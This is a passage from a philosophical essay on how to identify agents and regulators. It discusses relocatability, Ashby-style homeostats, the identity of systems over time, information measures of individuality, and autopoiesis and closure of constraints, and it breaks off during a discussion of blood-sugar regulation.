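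Rupert's measure can't replace relocatability, though, because its first step requires us to know whose behaviour we are studying. It also needs a subject that does many different things, which rules out thermostats. It does support the idea that we learn what belongs to a system by varying everything else.

### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby's homeostat sat on a bench, but he speculated about a mobile one that would look for bright light. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated such a machine to see whether the original design could adapt to a world with a lamp. He found that the machine took longer to settle when he added units and less time when he removed connections between them. This matters for relocatability because an adaptive system may need time to find new settings after a move. If we allow only a short time, we will tend to reject the more complicated systems.

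Two unconnected units were enough. Each affects the other only by moving the robot, which changes the light that reaches both. If we required the parts of an agent to affect one another directly, we would have to treat this robot as two agents or count the lamp as part of the agent. Asking instead which parts have to move together lets us count both units as parts of one robot and exclude the lamp.

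Battle then built a physical version, which he describes in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Two units drive its left and right motors, and four light sensors face outwards around its body. Every three seconds, the machine checks whether the light has fallen below a minimum or a motor has got stuck at its limit. If so, it picks new random strengths for the connections from the sensors to the motors. If a set of strengths lasts a minute (20 checks), Battle counts it as stable.

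The robot found many stable solutions, but in a lot of them it spun on the spot. In a more interesting one, it drove backwards round the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below the minimum. When Battle put the light on the robot's other side in his equations without changing the connections, he found no stable solution.

This is mixed evidence that the robot would pass the test. Spinning keeps the light steady, but so would standing still, as a stone beside the lamp does. A relocatable system has to get back to the light from somewhere darker. Battle's robot relies for much of this on a separate built-in routine, which returns it to a set distance from the lamp whenever it strays too far. He also tested it with only one lamp and nothing else to deal with, so we can't tell how many other places it would cope with.

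The experiment shows that a design can still work after a large change of surroundings. Battle took the number of units and the pattern of connections from his simulations, and they worked in a physical robot with real motors. The exact strengths of the connections didn't have to carry over, since the robot could find new ones by trial and error. In his online demonstration, *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* (2014), visitors can swap the simulated robot's eyes and watch whether it settles again, though he advises reloading the page if it gets stuck.

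### Which surroundings?

Every regulator fails in some surroundings. A dog can't keep its body warm at the bottom of the sea, and a thermostat doesn't survive in a furnace. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on systems that move towards a small set of target states, treats this as true of all such systems. In its example, a sleeping dog that is moved a few inches still finds its water bowl when it wakes up, but a large enough change will push any system too far for it to recover. The definition says "most surroundings in some stated class" because it would be unreasonable to require a system to work everywhere.

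Researchers who model agents set similar limits. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) describes a simulated agent with two internal regions that interact with an environment. The researchers could adjust the feedback loops in those regions so that the agent kept working as an integrated whole across a range of environments, because they had already chosen both the agent and the range.

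In the heated room, the choice of class changes the answer. The strip fails in a room without a heater, but an electrician can wire it into a room that already has one, and then it works perfectly well without its old heater. The boundary grows as the surroundings provide less:

| Class of surroundings | What has to go in the van |
|---|---|
| Rooms with a heater ready to connect | The strip and its lever |
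| Rooms with a gas supply but no heater | The strip, lever and heater |
| Rooms with no gas supply | The strip, lever, heater and a gas cylinder |
| Open fields | All of these, with walls and a roof |

The last row covers an apparent counterexample. Removal firms sometimes move a whole house by lorry to another plot, where the thermostat works as before, so the house passes the test with its walls included. We can reply that the walls didn't need to move, because the equipment would have worked in any house already at the destination. But they did need to move if the plot was empty. People who disagree about whether the walls are part of the regulator can each defend their answer by choosing a suitable class of destinations.

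Still, this is better than the original disagreement, because once we have agreed on the class of surroundings, anyone can check the answer by moving the system, without deciding how many of the room's loops to count. We might also choose the class on independent grounds, such as where a thing of that type usually operates, which for a dog would be the places where dogs live. This works for familiar animals, but with something like a termite colony, we would have to decide what type of thing it was before we knew where its surroundings began.

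### Life that can't leave

Gardeners can transplant a sapling, but digging up a mature oak will probably kill it. The oak still regulates some things, and we can test that by changing its surroundings instead of moving it, as we did when we connected the room to other equipment. *The ground of optimization* notes that a tree continues to grow if someone moves the soil around, removes leaves or cuts off a branch, and that it may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base.

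According to the same essay, we may not always be able to separate what regulates from what it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, we can point to the robot. But on the essay's account, no part of a growing tree does the work on the rest, so we should describe the whole system instead. This is a good reason not to look for a small controller inside the tree. We can still ask whether the tree needs this particular soil, which is all that relocatability requires.

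Most aphids have *Buchnera* bacteria inside some of their cells. The bacteria make nutrients that are scarce in the plant sap that aphids eat. Biologists can't grow these bacteria outside the insect, and an aphid without them grows badly and has few if any young. The pair does well if we move it to another suitable plant, so relocatability favours counting the two as one system, which may be right. But if we take the insides of aphid cells as the class of surroundings, the bacteria may count as a system of their own.

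The members of a Portuguese man-of-war can't live apart either, so the colony passes in open water and its members fail. A newborn rabbit is harder to classify. *Behavioral mereology* (2019) is an essay on a mathematical version of mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It uses a baby rabbit to show how a part can change when it separates from the whole. Before birth, everything the baby does is part of something its mother does, but afterwards it starts to behave independently. For temperature, though, the change is gradual. Newborn rabbits have almost no fur and depend on a warm nest, so they pass only if we restrict the class to nests, but a few weeks later they pass in a field.

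The essay also warns that a part may behave quite differently once separated from the whole. So we can't tell whether a part is relocatable just by watching it in place. We have to move it, or know enough about how it works to predict what would happen if we did.

### Kidneys and cells

Requiring that the system can be moved still leaves us with cells, organs and whole people, one inside another, because all of them can be moved. A transplanted kidney goes on helping to regulate water and salts in its new body. Laboratories still grow cells descended from those that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and in a dish of suitable fluid, such cells keep the sodium inside them low and the potassium high.

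The cells are the easier case because they keep their own contents steady, which is a different task from keeping a person's blood steady. We can therefore accept both the cells and the person as regulators without counting one thing twice. The kidney depends on the recipient's brain, which releases vasopressin in response to the state of the blood and so largely controls how much water the kidney retains. The kidney does sense some things itself, including the pressure of the blood that reaches it. But it regulates water mainly in bodies that already have the sensor, much as the strip works in rooms that already have a heater.

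Imagining an organ moved to another body also helps with an example that *The ground of optimization* sets aside. A person working to make money couldn't do it without a liver, so is the liver trying to make money? The essay compares this with asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, and concludes that the question has no answer in general. But suppose a surgeon transplants the liver into someone who cares only about surfing. It will help regulate his blood sugar, but it won't make him try to get rich. The liver is therefore relocatable as a regulator of blood sugar but not as a seeker of money.

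Our second rule, of leaving out whatever could have stayed behind, works less well for bodies than for heaters. A dog needs only one kidney to live, so it passes if we leave out either one but fails if we leave out both. The rule therefore gives us two slightly different dogs, each with one kidney. It also leaves out the tail, since a dog can live without it.

We could relax the rule and keep any part that helps in at least some surroundings. A second kidney helps if disease damages the other one, and a sled dog's tail helps when the dog covers its nose with it while sleeping in the snow. The relaxed rule includes the whole dog, except perhaps for a few hairs, but it also includes the winter jacket that the owner puts on the dog in January. We can't exclude the jacket on the grounds that another jacket would do, because a surgeon could also replace a kidney with another one.

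### The bowl goes in the van too

Requiring that a system can be moved is more useful for showing which parts belong to a regulator than for showing whether there is anything worth calling an agent. A ball in a bowl meets the requirement, because if we move both to another level surface and push the ball, it still rolls back to the centre. A toilet cistern also meets it in any house with running water. The requirement has the small benefit of excluding a cup of tea, which cools to the temperature of whatever room it is in.

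One response is to look at what directs the behaviour. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that goal-directedness comes from *fields* outside the thing that has the goal, which are larger structures that surround and guide it. Agency depends on fields inside the thing, and it comes in degrees according to how many layers these fields form. On this approach, we could say that the bowl guides the ball from outside, so the ball loses its guidance when we put it on a flat table, whereas an animal takes much of its guidance with it when it moves.

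This fits the ball alone, but if we treat the ball and bowl as one system, the guidance is inside and travels with it. We could reply that the system has only one very simple layer, so it has almost no agency. That is reasonable, but it relies on the depth of a system's organization to make a distinction that neither feedback nor relocatability could make.

### Recognising it on arrival

In all these cases, we have assumed that we can recognise the system after the move. With the strip and heater this seems easy, because the builder puts the same pieces of metal in the van and takes them out again. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, calls it a truism that a thing is what it is wherever it is, but he adds the condition that the change of place mustn't change what it is.

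It is hard to tell whether a system that adapts meets this condition. When Battle's robot picks new connections, it keeps its wheels and sensors, but Battle, following the historian of cognitive science Margaret Boden, describes the result as in effect a new machine. Suppose we carry the robot to another room, where it changes its connections three times before it settles near the lamp. Either the robot we carried passed the test, or it failed and a different machine passed.

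## What makes it the same system over time?

Battle's robot raises a problem for every regulator. We can say that a system keeps its temperature steady only if the same system is there before and after. Suppose that at each moment of a spring day, some of the air in a town is at exactly 18 °C. At ten in the morning it's the air on a sunny doorstep, at noon the air in a shaded yard, and at three the air at the top of some cellar stairs. If "the system" means whatever air is at 18 °C, its temperature never changes, so it would count as a perfect regulator even if nobody in the town had any heating.

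Nobody would accept this regulator, because the air on the doorstep and the air in the yard are different air. But a dog's matter, position and condition also change over the years, so we need a reason to count the dog as one thing and the 18-degree air as many. Similarity can't be the reason, because identity is not similarity, as the philosopher Wiggins stresses in *Sameness and Substance Renewed*. Two thermostats from one production line are alike but are two things, and a puppy is very unlike the old dog it becomes but is the same animal.

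### What might stay the same

The strictest answer is that a system stays the same only while it consists of exactly the same matter. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, the English philosopher John Locke points out that a mass of matter is no longer the same mass if we add or remove one atom. By that standard, a thermostat stops being the same system when it loses a fleck of rust, and so does a dog when it eats breakfast.

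Symons (2010), in *The Individuality of Artifacts and Organisms*, explains why requiring most of the matter to stay doesn't work for a ship whose crew gradually replaces its planks. Any limit on how much must stay would be arbitrary. If the limit is half, a ship with 51 per cent of its original parts is still the same ship and one with 49 per cent is not, although the two are nearly identical.

The set point is a worse candidate. A system defined by its target of 20 degrees would stop existing each night when the target dropped, and a person with a fever would be someone else until the fever broke. Defining systems by their set points would also make all thermostats set to 20 degrees the same thermostat.

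Organisation is a better guide than matter to whether something is the same system over time. Locke observes that an oak is the same oak after it has grown from a small plant and lost its branches, and that a colt is the same animal as the horse it becomes. An oak differs from particles that are merely stuck together because its parts take in and distribute nourishment, and so make more wood, bark and leaves. It remains the same plant as long as this one life continues, even though its matter changes.

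Locke compares an animal with a watch, whose parts are also organised for a purpose. Unlike an animal, a watch gets its motion from outside, so it can be in perfect order without running. A thermostat can likewise be in working order but inactive, as when the heating is off in summer.

Locke also requires continuity, because otherwise two watches with the same organisation would count as one watch. He says one thing can't have two beginnings. This causes some trouble for machines that can be taken apart. If a repairman dismantles a thermostat, cleans it and reassembles it an hour later, then either it existed for that hour as a heap of parts, or the reassembled thermostat is a new one. Most people would accept that a thermostat can exist as a heap of parts, but not that a dog can.

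A system can also persist when its organisation changes, as when a caterpillar turns into a moth. DiFrisco and Mossio, in *Diachronic Identity in Complex Life Cycles*, require a continuous causal process that links each form of organisation to the next, however much the matter and the functions change. Such a process also links a mother to her young, so they add that identity ends when the number of organised systems changes through division or merging. Alvarado and Unwin (2017), in *Condiciones de identidad para organismos*, instead require that the earlier organism's self-preserving activity produced the later organism.

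A system identified only by its history can change without limit and still count as the same system. Montévil and Mossio (2020), in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, note that biologists class limbless snakes as tetrapods because they descend from an animal with four limbs. For experiments, where a result about one mouse has to hold for the next, they recommend combining history with organisation, and they expect the resulting identity to weaken over time.

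### Two heating systems

Suppose a repairman replaces the strip in the heated room this year and the heater next year. He keeps the old parts and installs them together in his own house. One house now has the system that has heated the same room all along, and the other has all the original parts. Thomas Hobbes first noticed this puzzle with two ships, one repaired plank by plank and the other built from the discarded planks.

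The philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that the repaired ship is the original. The old planks would still have made up the original if nobody had renovated it, but while they lie in a warehouse, they aren't part of any ship. The same reasoning favours the first house, because the old strip regulated nothing during its year in the repairman's cupboard. Symons thinks an artefact is the individual it is mostly because of the function its designer chose, but both systems perform that function, so it doesn't settle which is the original.

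Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, thinks that one individual has become two, and that the question of which is the original has no answer beyond that history. He bases this on how disturbances spread. Before the planks came off, a change to any part of the ship would have affected both later ships, the repaired one through the hull and the other through the old planks. Afterwards, a change to one ship has no effect on the other.

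Whether a system has maintained homeostasis depends on which later system counts as the same one. Suppose the room was at 18 °C last winter and still is, while the repairman's draughty house is at 14 °C. The original system has kept its temperature steady if it is the one in the first house, but not if it is the one in the repairman's house.

### The same what?

Wiggins holds that we can single something out only if there is an answer to the question "What is it?", such as "a horse" or "a tree". The kind of thing it is determines which changes it can survive, so singling it out now already involves its past and future. Locke had made a similar point about the oak and the mass of matter when he wrote that "identity is not applied to the same thing" in the two cases. Identity itself is the same relation for oaks and lumps. Once we know which thing we are talking about, a later thing either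 is that thing or isn't.

If the thermostat in the heated room is moved to another house and a new one is installed in its place, it is still the same thermostat, and the first house still has the same heating system. The thermostat and the heating system are different things that shared parts for a few years, so both claims can be true.

The approach has trouble with things that belong to two kinds at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wiggins, Substances, and Sortals* describes a sword-stick whose owner removes the blade and fills the cane with resin. It is no longer a sword, but it seems to be the same walking stick. Wiggins replied that the sword-stick ceases to exist and a walking stick replaces it, a reply the encyclopedia calls ad hoc. The philosopher Michael Ayers thought that we pick out physical things by how their matter holds together, whatever we call them. That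 accounts for the stick, but not for a system made up of a strip and a heater at opposite ends of a room.

The bigger difficulty is that someone searching for agents may not know what kind of thing they have found. Many quaking aspen trunks can grow from one network of roots, so when a forester fells a trunk, it is unclear whether an individual has died or has only lost a part. Evolving Thoughts' *What is an individual?* (2007) concludes that each kind of individual is a separately evolved trait, so we shouldn't expect aspens and mammals to be individuals in the same way. If so, a criterion meant to cover every agent can't rely on a single rule about persistence.

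Knowing that something belongs to the kind "homeostatic system" doesn't always settle whether it remains the same system over time. Even if such a system exists for as long as it regulates, we can't tell whether a thermostat rewired to control a fridge is the same regulator or a new one.

### Halves and copies

If we cut a planarian flatworm across the middle, each half can grow into a whole worm. Elliott Sober considered the same problem with the hydra, a small freshwater animal, and concluded that the old animal has ended and two new ones have begun. Lowe agreed about an amoeba that divides evenly, because choosing either half as the original would be arbitrary. DiFrisco and Mossio's rule about numbers gives the same result.

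That argument depends on the halves being equal. If we cut off only the tip of the tail, and it too grows into a worm, it seems obvious that the large piece is the old worm. The answer has to change at some size between a sliver and a half, which is the same problem we had with the ship that is 51 per cent original.

David Lewis's approach avoids the conclusion that a healthy worm stops existing when it is cut in two. Symons reports that Lewis compared such cases to two roads that share a stretch before they part. On this view, there were two worms all along, sharing all their matter until the cut, though for practical purposes we could count them as one. The drawback is that the number of worms in a dish today depends on whether someone cuts one tomorrow.

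Suppose a worm was cut in two last week and each half is now a living worm. We can count two regulators in the dish without deciding what became of the original worm. But to say that one of them has kept its salts steady for a month, we have to decide whether it is the same worm that existed before the cut.

Exact copies raise the opposite problem. Imagine two flats with identical rooms, thermostats and temperature records, so that nothing inside them tells them apart. Doubrovinski's test is to disturb one of them. If we open a window in the first flat and the second stays warm, there are two systems.

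He also shows that watching without interfering isn't enough. His example uses two cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Each cell holds two digits. In the first automaton, nothing changes. In the second, the first digit in each cell stays where it is and the second digit moves one cell to the right at every step. Each automaton starts with two copies of a pattern side by side in the first digits, and zeros for all the second digits. Moving zeros changes nothing, so the two automata look the same forever. But if we change some second digits in the left-hand copy to ones, the ones eventually reach the right-hand copy in the second automaton but not in the first.

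### Carrying information forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This definition is meant to find individuals without first knowing what kind of thing they are. They imagine visitors to another planet who have measurements but no idea what its life looks like.

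They measure information in bits. A fair coin toss has an *entropy*, H, of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The *mutual information* between X and Y is how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Let S be the present state of the system, E the present state of its surroundings, and S′ the system's next state. We can split what S and E together tell us about S′ in two ways:

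I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The bar means "once we know". The first line gives the system credit for everything that its own past predicts, even if the surroundings would have predicted it too. The second gives the surroundings credit first. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from this:

- *Organismal individuality*, A* = I(S′; S), is what the system's past tells us about its future.
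- *Colonial individuality*, A = I(S′; S | E), is what the system's past adds once we know the surroundings.
- *Environmental determination*, nC = I(S′; E | S), is what the surroundings add once we know the system.

For example, suppose the system is a room that is either warm or cold, and the weather is either mild or frosty. Warm and cold are equally likely, as are mild and frosty. In the first three rows, the present weather is independent of the room's present state.

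| How the room's next state arises | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It follows the weather | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It is warm if room and weather now match (warm and mild, or cold and frosty), and cold otherwise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It follows the weather, which already matches the room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, neither the room nor the weather predicts anything alone, but together they predict the next state exactly. In the last row, each predicts it exactly on its own. Krakauer and colleagues call the difference A* − A NTIC, and it is −1 in the third row and +1 in the last. They associate high values with information about the surroundings that a system already contains, perhaps by inheritance, and low values with information it gets through continuing interaction.

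Krakauer and colleagues' own example also has two binary units, but with some randomness. Three numbers control how strongly the system's next state depends on its present state, on its surroundings, and on the combination of the two. In one version, the surroundings change at only about 1.8 per cent of steps. If the system copies them one step late, A* is 0.87 bits, A is zero and nC is 0.13. Krakauer and colleagues describe systems with similar values of the three numbers as adapting to their surroundings. But the temperature in an unheated shed also follows slow changes in the weather, so a high A* doesn't show that a system is doing anything for itself.

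### A good score for a rock

A rock scores even higher than the shed. Let S be whether the rock has a scratch on it. If the scratch is there now, it will be there at the next step, whatever the weather, so the rock belongs in the first row of the table, with the highest possible scores for both kinds of individuality.

Suppose a thermostat is so good that the air in a room is always warm an hour later, whether it's warm or cold now. The next state is certain, so its entropy and all three measures are zero. The better a regulator controls a quantity, the less information that quantity can carry from the past.

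Doubrovinski's account has the same tension. He requires an individual's contents to change by only a few bits at each step, so a ship can eventually lose all its original planks. He also requires the individual to carry disturbances forward, so that its later state reveals what happened to it, but a regulator removes disturbances. If we warm the air in our heated room by 2 degrees, only about a hundredth of a degree remains after five hours. A dog does both, since its temperature recovers after a cold bath but its scars remain.

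So persistence and regulation must involve different features of the system. In the room, the lever's position persists and keeps the air temperature steady. Krakauer and colleagues accept that their measures need a further condition. They say individuals in adaptive systems often have homeostatic mechanisms that monitor internal states and reduce deviations, and that these mechanisms help us separate living things from merely physical ones.

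### Do persistence and regulation give one answer?

Requiring both regulation and persistence excludes a rock, which regulates nothing, and loops that exist only briefly. Two strangers who match their pace for half a minute on a pavement form a feedback loop, but it ends when one of them walks another way. We can't set one minimum lifetime for everything, because if a dog is an agent, so is a mayfly, despite its much shorter life. A fairer requirement would be that a loop last much longer than it takes to correct a disturbance.

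Persistence also rules out some of the 128 candidate systems in the heated room. If the guests and invitations drop out when the party ends, five of the seven idle variables remain, including the weather, the window and the gas supply, which leaves 32 candidates.

The information measures don't remove them either. Suppose nobody touches the lever, which is equally likely to be high or low. Its A* is one bit. If we add a rock on the windowsill, scratched or not, A* rises to two bits, and with a thousand such rocks it would be 1,001. Krakauer and colleagues show that A* can rise or stay the same as a system grows, but never fall. If we add some variables, ΔS, to the system, then

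new A* = A* + I(ΔS′; S | S′) + I(S′, ΔS′; ΔS | S)

and neither of the added terms can be negative. They conclude that finding exact boundaries would require a cost for size. But if we charge half a bit for every variable, each rock still adds half a bit.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter rule to groups of species. A group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. That rule could produce a boundary, but only with a score that can fall when something is added, and A* can't. Doubrovinski excludes the rocks by requiring the parts to affect one another directly. He still gets individuals inside individuals, which he thinks is right for cells and organisms. In one of his automata, any pattern splits into four copies, and his test for preferred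 boundaries can't favour one patch of the grid over another of the same shape.

The number of individuals can also change over time. *Community First Theory* used non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) to follow single-celled *Tetrahymena* as they divided. Soon after division, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings, so on this measure one cell doesn't become two at the moment it splits. When the community had grown to eight cells, 27 per cent largely determined their own next states, though some of the coupling returned before the next division.

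### Changing in order to last

A system's identity over time may lie in a process rather than in anything fixed. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) describes identity as constant self-reconfiguration. It distinguishes three ways to cope with a disturbance: *inertia* (resisting the change), *elasticity* (returning to the earlier state) and *plasticity* (reorganising into a new one). The heated room has some elasticity. Battle's robot shows plasticity because it finds new connections when the old ones fail.

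Their model of inertia is a system that tends to follow a characteristic path but gets random jolts. Compared with the expected path, the probability of another path is roughly

e^(−D / N)

where D adds up the squared departures from the expected motion and N measures the noise. With D at 1, lowering N from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces this figure from about 0.14 to about 0.00005, so a system with little noise hardly ever strays. But if the surroundings change so much that the system can no longer model them well, it will drift off its path anyway, and it then has to treat some new path as acceptable. They compare this to a material that behaves quite differently above and below a certain temperature, although the same physical law governs it throughout.

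This is a good reply to anyone who identifies a system by its state or its set point. On this view, the robot that settled near the lamp in the second room was the one we carried there, because finding new connections is how it survives. The reply is weaker as a general account of identity. A dog that dies also leaves its usual path and settles into a new stable state, at room temperature. If any new state can be acceptable, this view has to count the dog's death as successful adaptation.

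Albarracin and Sakthivadivel illustrate identity with a Russian doll whose outer layers change while the innermost doll stays intact. They say their framework assumes there is a "thing" from the start. We therefore have to identify a system before we can use the framework to describe how it changes and survives.

An hour after a dog dies, its body has nearly all the same matter and the same shape, and it has existed continuously. Locke would say the animal no longer exists, because it remained the same animal through all its earlier changes by continuing the same life, and that life has ended. To apply his answer to an unfamiliar system, we would have to say which of its activities count as its life.

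## Must an agent maintain itself?

A dog breathes, digests, replaces worn-out cells and looks for food, and if it stopped doing these things it would soon stop existing. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but doing so doesn't keep the thermostat in existence, and it remains undamaged if the heating fails. Many theoretical biologists think we can use this difference to identify which activities count as a system's life. On their view, the loops that matter are those the system's own existence depends on, and we can trace them to find out whether there is an agent and where it ends.

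This gives a quick answer to the puzzle of the dog's winter jacket, which also helps keep the dog warm and travels with it. The dog's body builds and repairs its kidneys but not the jacket, so the kidneys are part of the dog and the jacket isn't.

Requiring an agent to maintain itself also rules out rocks, which score highly on Krakauer's measures of individuality. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that a rock persists because it is hard and chemically inert, whereas an organism persists as a pattern of activity that keeps regenerating itself.

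### A network that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". They wanted to describe living things without mentioning any particular chemistry. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* explains their definition as a network of processes with two properties. The first is *self-production*, meaning the processes make the components that keep those processes going. The second is *self-individuation*, meaning the network marks itself off from its surroundings.

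A bacterium's enzymes turn food into more enzymes and into the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting too far apart to react, and it would decay if they stopped making its molecules. The bacterium therefore has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer drawing it.

Nehaniv and a colleague built a computer model of a self-producing system to reconsider whether it needs a boundary in space, such as a membrane. If it doesn't, we have to find its limits by working out which processes belong to its network.

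Autopoiesis is also all or nothing, since a cell either still makes itself or no longer does, so it doesn't explain why falling sugar is bad for a bacterium that is still intact. In 2005 Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the capacity to tell whether changes lead towards or away from the limits of survival, and to turn the first kind into the second before reaching those limits. An adaptive bacterium swims towards sugar while it still has reserves.

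### Three conditions

Di Paolo, Barandiaran and Rohde later defined agency by three conditions. One of them, *individuality*, requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. They describe such a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps at least one other to continue, and would run down without the others. A bacterium meets this condition. A thermostat seems not to, because a factory made its parts, an electrician repairs them, and people define it as a single thing.

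*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does nearly all the work. Statistics don't help much either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the terms of the interaction:

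dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the system changes p, one or more of those conditions, during some period T. The diver's legs change p when they push her off the rock, because she is then in free fall. A bacterium changes p when it reverses the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it.

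A thermostat arguably does the same when its strip switches the heater on. But if we treat the heater's output as one more variable, the strip and the air simply affect each other, and the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the choice between these descriptions is often up to the modeller, so this condition doesn't clearly exclude thermostats.

*Normativity* requires the interaction to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A thermostat with a bent strip fails only by the occupant's standard, because nothing about the thermostat makes 26 °C worse than 20 °C. A bacterium that swims away from sugar fails by a standard that follows from what it needs to survive.

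Barandiaran and colleagues judge the first four cases below, and the last row applies the same conditions to the thermostat.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
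| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No |

Staying within healthy limits isn't enough to make something an agent. When a mother cat keeps her kitten warm, the kitten's temperature stays within those limits, but the mother is the agent in that interaction.

### A cell that can fail by degrees

Saying that norms come from a system's own organisation does not show how to derive one. In most models of adaptive behaviour, the modeller decides in advance how little food or water is fatal. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) wanted to derive this limit from the system's chemistry. They also thought Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity was too vague to use for measurement, because it applies when a system is "sufficiently close" to its limit but doesn't specify how close.

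Their model cell has only two quantities. A is the concentration of all the chemicals that help to make more of themselves, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of food can combine into three units of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays. With their constants,

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

If F stays at 1.4, A can come to rest at 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. If A starts above 1.76, it moves to 7.57 and the cell lives. If it starts below 1.76, it falls to 0 and the cell dies. So 1.76 is the boundary between survival and death at this level of food, and nobody chose it. When F is below about 1.1, the only resting point is 0, and the cell starves however much A it has. For example, a cell with A at 5 grows when F is 1.4 but shrinks when F is 1.0.

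Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states of the cell into three regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if the food stays as it is. In the *precarious* region, it will die unless the food increases. In the *terminal* region, it will die however much the food increases, for example because its membrane can't let food in fast enough to save it. For each precarious state, they compute the slowest steady increase in food that would rescue the cell, and this number replaces the phrase "sufficiently close". A cell with plenty of A needs only a slow increase, while one that is low on both A and food needs a fast one.

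They then let the cell move around a space where food is densest at the centre. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, it swims straight ahead while food seems to be increasing and turns in a random direction when food seems to be decreasing. Its sensing is slightly unreliable. They started three cells at different distances from the centre. One moved the wrong way at first, turned round too late and died. Another also went the wrong way for a while, then reached the viable region, wandered out and came back. A simple line between life and death doesn't allow for a cell that makes mistakes and survives them.

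In a second version the cell always heads directly for the centre. It survives from some starting points where a cell that couldn't move would die, but from others it dies even though it moves in the right direction.

The model shows how a standard of success can follow from a system's chemistry, but it is less helpful for identifying the system. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single self-promoting reaction arguably isn't an individual, and that a cell whose food level dictates its movements arguably isn't the source of them. Because the cell responds only to F, it would swim the same way if we deleted its metabolism from the model. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making its movement depend on A as well, and note that experiments have shown that swimming depends on metabolism in many species of bacteria.

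### Parts that depend on one another for their upkeep

The individuality condition is worded too broadly, since it also covers the water cycle. Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill the sea, and water evaporates from the sea and falls as rain. Each process depends on another, helps another and would stop without the others. *A Tale of Two Principles* similarly objects that the accounts of life by Varela and the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen don't clearly separate living things from the water cycle or a candle flame. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) adds that autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up their own production, fits the definition of autopoiesis.

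Read literally, the condition fits even the on-off thermostat, because the strip's bending, the heating and the changes in the air would each stop without the others.

The stricter requirement is *closure of constraints*, which *Genealogies of organizational closure* describes as growing out of autopoiesis and Rosen's work. A *constraint* is a structure that affects a process but isn't changed by that process while it runs. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* gives the example of a cannon. When the powder explodes, the barrel directs the energy into moving the ball and is still there afterwards, but firing the cannon doesn't make another barrel.

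An organism's processes rebuild the structures that direct them. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, the vessels bring oxygen to the heart muscle, and each would soon die without the other. A set of such structures, or constraints, is closed when each depends on processes directed by others in the set to maintain it. Whether a structure counts as fixed depends on the timescale. An enzyme comes out of a single reaction unchanged, but over days or weeks it breaks down and the cell has to make a new one. The enzyme can therefore be a fixed structure for one process and the product of another.

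Hills direct rain into rivers, but the rain wears the hills down. In the heated room, the strip and the heater direct the flow of heat, but the heat doesn't repair them. According to *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, two things that influence each other have feedback, but they are closed only if together they produce and maintain the constraints that let them operate. None of the room's 128 candidate systems is closed in this sense.

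Closure can also avoid the earlier circularity, in which we had to know what the organism was before we could pick out its homeostatic processes. We can first look for a set of parts that maintain one another, call that set the organism, and then ask which processes serve it.

We need to require that all the parts connect. Otherwise two bacteria in separate dishes would count as one system, since every part of the pair depends on some other part. So we should take the largest group in which each part helps maintain every other, directly or through a chain of other parts. This is the earlier largest-set rule with maintenance in place of influence, and it is an improvement because a passing cloud influences many things but maintains few of them.

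### What keeps blood sugar steady

Bich, Mossio and Soto use blood sugar to argue that closure explains regulation better than a feedback loop does. In the textbook loop, glucose rises after a meal and the pancreas releases the hormone insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and store it. Between meals the pancreas releases another hormone, glucagon, which makes the liver put glucose back into the blood. *Glycemia Regulation* accepts that this picture is useful, for instance in testing people for diabetes, but finds four faults in it:

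- It gives each job to a definite place, though one organ may do several jobs and several organs may share one.
- It treats every link in the chain as the same kind of cause.
- It gives no reason to look for other influences, such as the gut and the nervous system.
- It takes the target for granted.

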